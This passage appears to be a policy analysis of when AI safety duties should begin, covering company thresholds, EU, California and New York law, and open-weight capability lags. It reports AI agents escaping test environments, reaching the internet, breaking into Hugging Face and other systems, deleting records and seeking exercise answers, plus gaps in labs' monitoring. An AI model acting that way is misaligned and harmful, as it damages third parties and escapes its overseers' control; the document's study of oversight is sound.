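The third row isn't in the policy. It covers the cases left over from the first two, which are the ones the argument about rivals is meant for. A separate commitment applies at any level of capability. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other situations and would strongly consider doing so.

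The first commitment resembles an availability exemption, since the duty to delay ends when others catch up. But Anthropic considers what competitors have developed or will soon develop, including models that nobody outside those companies can use. This suits the danger better than a comparison with products on sale, because a rival's unreleased model can speed up that rival's research just as a released one can.

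An agreement between companies would remove much of the need for such conditions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for industry-wide safety standards, including limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, ideally under regulations that countries coordinate.

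Until something like that exists, each company has to guess what the others have. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its situations applies. It would need evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, and in November it withheld evidence of its own progress from those competitors.

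## Unreleased models that affected the outside world in 2026

Company policies cover some unreleased models because a model might do harm before it has any customers. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a model it never meant to release. During the test, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

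OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents on difficult hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards to see how much they could do. The agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and searched other companies' computers for the answers to the exercises.

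GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller role in the incident. Its agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in a training run reaches the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
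| 9 July | An agent breaks into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

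OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, 55 days had passed since the first unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who led the July investigation did not grasp its significance.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used four accounts on four other services. The company reported no effect on its own customers' data. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident.

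Hugging Face had to defend itself against an unknown attacker. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, report that its staff first tried a released model from a leading American lab, but the model's safeguards hindered them. They switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The attacking models were running with fewer safeguards than the American model the staff had first tried.

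### Which triggers would have applied

| Trigger | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Never | Yes, but OpenAI reduced the safeguards for the test |
| First internal deployment | Only if training or testing counts | Yes |
| Dangerous test result | Only if OpenAI relied on earlier results | Yes, it already had a High rating |
| Training compute | Probably, if the threshold was low enough to cover Sol | Yes, at the same threshold |

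A duty that begins at release would not have covered the research model, however capable it became. But OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. It already had these safeguards but left them off in the original test.

A trigger at first internal deployment would have depended on whether running a test counts as deploying a model. This distinction matters in practice because OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before the incident, it concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring of internal agents had also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

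The agents broke into Hugging Face during the test that was supposed to measure their hacking ability, so precautions that depended on the test result would have come too late. A developer can avoid this problem by presuming that a new model is at least as dangerous as the last one of similar size. OpenAI had already given Sol a High rating for hacking, so it had good reason to treat the research model as High from the start.

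Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts thought the incident showed OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. Their case was reasonable because the agents found unknown flaws and exploited them without human help. But the Critical level also requires hardened targets, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face was one.

Training compute would have given the earliest warning because developers can estimate it in advance. But an availability exemption might then have cancelled the duty if officials had judged the research model similar enough to Sol. That would have been a mistake, since Sol's availability did not protect Hugging Face.

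None of these triggers would have guaranteed a better outcome. OpenAI's staff received a warning two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. The duty also has to differ between testing and release, because requiring all of a released product's safeguards during a hacking test would prevent the developer from learning what the model can do. A rule for testing would have to rely on isolation and monitoring.

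Lawmakers can also leave testing out of a rule by accident. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had announced the attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires companies to report certain serious events only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the break-in.

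### Counting similar incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of its own. It later found a fourth, from January 2026. The incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not intend the research model for general release.

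These models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because the environment, run by an outside testing partner, was connected to the internet by mistake. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, and 15 real systems ran harmful software that Mythos 5 had put online.

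The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from ordinary training, and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents together involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the wider search included so much work unrelated to hacking.

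Neither rate measures how often unreleased models cause harm. Anthropic's first review covered runs that could have had internet access, and the rate among runs that actually had it may have been much higher. There may also be incidents elsewhere that nobody has noticed, since two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not detected the intrusions themselves.

Hacking tests are also unusually risky because they reward persistence and some of the exercises may have no solution. In the OpenAI incident, 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. A model that goes to extremes on an impossible hacking exercise, with its safeguards reduced, might behave much better when writing a report.

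The incidents also provide little evidence that unreleased models are inherently more dangerous than released ones. Sol was already on sale when it took part. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test, and selected customers were already using that model. The better argument for early thresholds is that developers test models with fewer safeguards before release, which can expose outsiders to abilities that would be blocked for customers.

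### The August pause and Astra's release

On 7 August, less than three weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI found that Astra might be a Critical model. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios reports that on 19 July, in a separate test, another internal model from Astra's family gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks for rewards. The pause applied to its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, and restarted on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety.

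It is unclear how much the Critical threshold contributed to the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, but its August statement gave no start date, so the pause may have begun before the finding about Astra. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. The threshold most clearly affected Astra itself, because many tasks involving the model were still on hold on 18 August under the stricter security requirements.

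The new safeguards had three parts:

- stronger isolation of training and testing from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems;
- automated monitoring of models' reasoning, actions and internal activity;
- more training to make models respect limits and stop cheating on tasks.

OpenAI also made a useful change in procedure when it introduced the monitoring. If the system detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, staff had investigated an alert and let the test continue.

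OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing use, so 1,000 hours of processor time for the monitored models would require about 200 more for monitoring. The overhead varies widely between tasks, and the estimate leaves out research delays. Monitoring is a substantial expense, but a company spending billions on computing can afford it, at least for its most dangerous models.

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It went first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were due to get it in the following days. Fortune (2026) reported that approved Daybreak customers could use it for common defensive tasks, but only certain partners got its most advanced hacking abilities.

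Before the release, OpenAI had tested whether Astra would repeat the July behaviour. It took the hardest exercises from the same hacking test and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but simulated tests can miss important behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown how badly its models would behave in the company's own incidents.

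### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

No model had attacked anyone in the case that Anthropic and OpenAI described in a joint statement on 5 December. Researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

The findings had consequences before the public knew where they came from. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. Anthropic and OpenAI brought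 forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The danger to the public seems small for now. Both companies and both governments said there was no immediate threat, and the British agency's chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. But outsiders have little information to judge the danger for themselves. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* that nobody has named the affected standards or explained whether the weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the standards completely.

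Anthropic had been much more open about earlier discoveries. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had improved attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company could publish the details because neither attack affected systems in use.

A threshold that applies only when a model is released is poorly suited to this danger, because a mathematical discovery can spread without the model that produced it. Even if the companies deleted both models, the weaknesses would remain and the researchers would still know about them. Releasing the models would add another danger, since customers might use them to find the weaknesses again. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore strengthening safeguards on both commercial and internal models to stop them from helping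 with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Even a threshold that applies before release might not cover such a discovery. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking requires working attacks, and a weakness in the underlying mathematics may not lead to any for years. A rule could therefore require developers to report serious findings as well as dangerous models. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings voluntarily.

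The case also supports testing models before release, because the discovery gave defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. They have until somebody less careful finds the same weaknesses. Two companies found them separately, which suggests that others could too, but both are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether they were days or months apart.

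## Release and internal use in EU, California and New York law

OpenAI restricted Astra under its own policy, and both OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring some steps of this kind. All three laws tie their most detailed reports to a model's release, but each also covers some models before release.

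### When EU duties begin

The EU AI Act regulates both AI models and AI systems. A system is a model combined with whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window or access to a company's files. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines two ways a company can bring AI into use. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, including the company's own use in the EU. This second definition covers internal use most clearly, but it applies only to systems, not to models.

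The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers have to test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, while Kimi K2 is below it.

Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. The American AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted published weights altogether.

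A developer that plans to put a model on the EU market can have legal duties before training begins. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run, and expects the developer to assess and reduce its risks from then on. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations. A company that decides on 1 March to train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if it plans to release the model in November.

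These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A model that never reaches the EU market

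It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company keeps for itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question. Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, sets out the case for coverage in roughly these steps:

1. Staff rarely use a bare model. They connect it to tools, code and data, which turns it into a system.
2. When the company starts using that system in the EU, it puts the system into service.
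3. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, treats a developer's own model as placed on the market once it is in a system that the developer has put into service.

Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to the copy of the recital published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adopts this reading and limits the exemption to models without systemic risk.

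The Commission's 2025 guidelines are more cautious. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot on sale might therefore count as placed on the market, while one that only plans experiments for the next model might not.

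Companies have good arguments that the EU AI Act doesn't cover models they use only internally. The article on the Act's scope mentions models only when a company places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but don't let recitals override them. An American company could also let only its staff in the US use the model, on computers there. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in Europe used the system's output, such as its research results, but no court seems to have ruled on this.

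The Act has a separate exemption for models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow, by analogy with EU chemicals law. That law is more lenient about laboratory work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year than about research to develop a product. On this view, the exemption would cover research on a small model that a company had deliberately trained to misbehave, but not agents that speed up work on its next commercial model. The analogy is sensible, but a company could reply that EU data-protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

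Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos Preview in the EU, and the Commission tried for weeks to get access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. In Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026), a Commission spokesman said that the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic had signed, obliged the company to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

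The Act itself gave the Commission less to rely on. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, found it unclear whether the Act would apply to a model that nobody in the EU could use, even if someone elsewhere used it to break into European computers. Anthropic's clearest obligation therefore came from a voluntary code that it had signed.

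### A standard that moves with the best models

Crossing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which is the legal test. These are capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Commission has confirmed that this level is not fixed and that it expects the level to change.

Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on a measure of overall ability this year and 150 in two years. A model that scores 100 meets the test now, but a new model with the same score in two years would not, even though it could do the same harm. If training it took more than 10^25 operations, its developer would still have to notify the Commission and rebut the presumption that the model meets the test. If the Commission agreed, the extra duties would end. The developer couldn't rebut the presumption by pointing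 to its safeguards, because the Commission classifies models by what they can do without them.

The European Commission, in its answers to common questions, justifies the moving standard partly by arguing that society may adapt to more advanced models. This is fairly convincing for hacking, because defenders can use each generation of models to find and fix the flaws that attackers could exploit with the same generation. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen doesn't become safer when a better model comes out, unless vaccines or controls on laboratory supplies have improved in the meantime. The Commission can partly address this problem by designating a weaker model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

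The legal definition of systemic risk also covers models trained with relatively little computing power, such as 8 × 10^24 operations, if they match the best models. But the guidelines base the duty to notify on the 10^25 threshold, so officials might have to discover such a model themselves.

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. They warned, in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that the threshold had suited a handful of models when the Act passed but might soon become unsuitable. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from many benchmarks into a simple measure of ability.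 This would track the state of the art better than training compute does, but it could miss a model that is exceptional only at hacking, as could the benchmarks in the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Act doesn't specify whether unreleased models count among "the most advanced". On a literal reading most do not, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research before release. Excluding them makes the law stricter for other developers. Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 and a lab has an unreleased model that scores 150. If the unreleased model counted, a competitor about to release a model that scores 100 could argue that its own was no longer among the most advanced. Excluding it keeps the competitor's model covered. The unreleased model would easily meet the Act's capability test, but the Act might not apply to it at all.

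### Similarly safe models

Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to continue developing, using or selling it only if they judge those risks acceptable.

The Code lightens some duties for a model that resembles one already judged safe. Signatories can skip independent outside testing if they show that their model is "similarly safe" to another that complies with the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They also don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if the model is "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Similarity depends partly on benchmark results. The signatory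 must also know enough about the other model's design, abilities and safeguards, which is easy for its own models but difficult for a rival's closed ones.

This provision resembles an availability exemption, but the company has to point to a model whose risks somebody has assessed and found acceptable. An equally capable model on the market is not enough by itself. Suppose a company has assessed a model that solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks. It could rely on that assessment for a similar new model that also solves 50, but not for one that solves 70, even if a competitor sells a model that solves 80.

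### California's rules on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, explicitly mentions internal use. It applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including operations used in any later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new one. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have further duties, including publishing a safety framework.

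Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or test it. A restricted release can therefore count as deployment. If Mythos Preview was above the compute threshold, giving it to companies so they could defend their own systems was probably a deployment, but giving it to an outside evaluator was not.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify four duties that also cover internal use. A large developer has to:

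- describe in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight;
- review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months;
- state in incident reports whether internal use was involved.

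The law doesn't forbid companies from using or releasing a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which CMS called "hardly a major disincentive". For companies that spend billions on computing, bad publicity from breaking the law might do more damage than the fine.

SB 53's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, and it does not adjust automatically as models advance. From 2027, a state agency must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The threshold may already be too high, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations. If California counts operations the same way Anthropic does, SB 53 did not require transparency reports for those models. The EU presumption would cover any of them trained with more than 10^25 operations.

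The law does stop developers from discounting dangerous information because a rival's model already provides it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, such as instructions in a textbook, but only if the source is something other than a large general-purpose AI model. OpenAI and Google similarly compare their models with a world without such systems.

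Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's code is broader. Kwon and Casper note that it requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases the model. This requirement applies only to models that the Act covers.

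### New York's amended law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became weaker on internal use before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for purposes such as training and evaluation. It also prohibited any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could therefore have broken the law by letting its own staff use a dangerous model.

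Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to replace much of it with language from SB 53. The amended text has no such prohibition, and it now defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. It uses California's tests of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and its provisions on internal use are almost the same as California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

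New York kept some features of its own. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew their registration every two years. This gives the state a list of companies to watch, which California lacks. But the law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and unlike SB 53, it does not protect whistleblowers.

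| Law | When duties begin | A model used only inside the company | Does the standard move with the state of the art? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Before main training, once the developer expects to pass 10^25 operations, if the model is headed for the EU market | Disputed | Yes, though the 10^25 presumption stays until the Commission changes it |
| SB 53 | At deployment or extensive internal use | Covered above 10^26 operations | No |
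| RAISE Act | The same, from 1 January 2027 | Covered above 10^26 operations, if partly in New York | No |

### What regulators cannot see

Even where a law covers internal use, a company has a lot of freedom to decide when its duties apply. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. Whether use is extensive could depend on how many staff use the model, how long they have used it or how much the company relies on the model's work. A company could run a model for months and still describe this as testing.

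Internal models also change constantly. Customers need stable versions of a product, but a company can retrain an internal model every day and give it new tools. Both states let developers set their own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures. Suppose a company's criteria exclude any change that improves a model by less than 5%, and the company then improves its model by 2% on each of 20 working days. The model would be about 49% better by the end of the month, but no change would have triggered a new disclosure. The three-monthly summary might mention this, but regulators would receive the company's description without the test results behind it.

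Kwon and Casper consider the lack of information a more basic problem. Officials can learn about a model on sale from sources such as customers' complaints and outside researchers' tests, but they have almost no such evidence about an internal model. They may need to know a model's training compute to establish that the law covers it, but often can't demand that number until they have shown that the law applies. The EU has a similar problem because its code requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mostly see the company's general safety framework.

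One solution would be to base duties on how a company uses a model internally. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on it for important work, whether it can reach sensitive systems and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's research model would have met the last condition in July 2026, although no customer ever used it. Regulators could instead set a threshold for the total computing power used to run a model. That is easier to measure, but it could cover a harmless model that thousands of staff use and miss a dangerous one that ran for only a weekend.

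Stix and colleagues addressed most of their proposals to the companies. They want developers to test a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals, before anyone uses it internally. Staff would get access according to need, and two new bodies would supervise internal use. Before that use began, companies would also give selected officials a report on each model's abilities and safeguards. They would plan with governments for emergencies, and governments could offer access to energy or help with security in exchange. This approach could start without new legislation, but companies could change the rules if they found them inconvenient.

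Developers fairly object that a report on an internal model could reveal trade secrets about how to build it. Kwon and Casper answer that other industries have solved this problem. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit trial plans before they test a new drug on people. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that such access is feasible for AI too. But Anthropic redacted some of the evidence before publication, so a regulator would need to see the withheld evidence itself and keep it safe from hackers and leaks.

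The burden on research is harder to dismiss. Researchers may try many versions of a model in a week, and formally assessing each one would slow down all their work, including safety work. Kwon and Casper argue that companies should apply the requirements they already meet for comparable products. This works for an assistant that staff use every day, but a hacking test needs a model with few safeguards, so a law would need separate rules for experiments. That brings back the problem of defining where an experiment ends. Companies would have a reason to stay just outside a precise definition, and they would argue with officials about what a vague one covers.

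### Federal proposals

The voluntary federal review cannot replace such a law, because it comes before a planned release and companies can decline to take part. Congress could easily leave the same gap, as shown by the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, officials could ask any covered developer for a model's code, training data and weights, but the ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal model for years without officials knowing to ask about it.

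In early December 2026, Transformer compared three newer proposals then before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they treat unreleased models differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so its main check comes at release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

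The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do the most about internal use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about unreleased models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a category that seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face well. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's rules on internal use could remain in force.

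## How long a release trigger lags

A rule that takes effect at release doesn't cover the time a lab spends using a model before then. If the rule has an availability exemption, the control then lasts only until others catch up, usually with open-weight models. Researchers have repeatedly measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but there is much less evidence on how far labs' internal models lead their products, because labs rarely publish the date when a new model first worked.

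### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model then scoring highest on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's gap, then averaged the gaps over all the days.

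The "not significantly better" standard shortens the measured gap. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index on many random resamples of the results and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of them. This test favors open models, and noisier data would make them look even closer. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap was six months.

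Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of individual releases using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score on 1 September. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

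The gap depends on how recently someone released a strong model. It grows by a day each day until the next strong release, when it drops, so the average gap across all days is usually longer than the lag at release.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, with length measured by the hours a human would need. That length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

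None of these estimates includes unreleased models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Fable 5.1 spent six weeks in internal use before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 135 days behind Anthropic's best model on 3 December, rather than 93. Epoch AI gives earlier private results as one reason its gap may be too short. Another reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

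Most people also can't run every model they can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### Why general rankings mislead about hacking

The gap between open-weight and frontier models has narrowed for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capabilities grew slightly, from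 three months to four.

A model's general lag is a poor guide to its hacking lag, which can be shorter or longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall but to the newer Opus 4.6 in hacking. Kimi K3's general score matched GPT-5.5's, but in a simulated attack on a company network it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.6.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag in general ability | Lag in hacking |
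|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 187 days (GPT-5.2) | 131 days (Opus 4.6) |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days (GPT-5.5) | 172 days (Opus 4.6) |

The network attack, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before, but produced no verified solutions on a harder set of challenges.

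Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more training, shows how quickly hacking ability can change while other scores barely move. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model's score on a test of long coding tasks rose from 56% to 61%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that its score on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33% to 81%. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but under a threshold based on the coding test, this would have counted as a minor update.

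Moonshot had also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks. The released model, trained without it, solved 81%, still more than twice as many as Kimi K3. Moonshot reported these figures from its own test.

An exemption based on a general ranking could lift controls on a model before anyone has shown that an open model matches its dangerous capabilities. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro placed above GPT-6 Astra on one such ranking. But OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for hacking, and Moonshot itself says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws. Such an exemption would have freed Astra from hacking controls when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, although nobody had shown that the open model could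 match Astra at hacking.

Hacking benchmarks can mislead too. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for its next model, reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, while Fable 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Fable 5 scored 78.0%. Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs both abilities. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison also scored between 77% and 85% on CyberGym, so the test barely separates them.

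### The Mythos timeline

Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for measuring the delays because Anthropic published the date staff first used it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives that date as 24 February 2026, when the first early version became available inside the company after an alignment review. The review took 24 hours, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The table counts the days from first internal use until each trigger would have imposed a duty.

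| Trigger | Date in 2026 | Days left uncovered |
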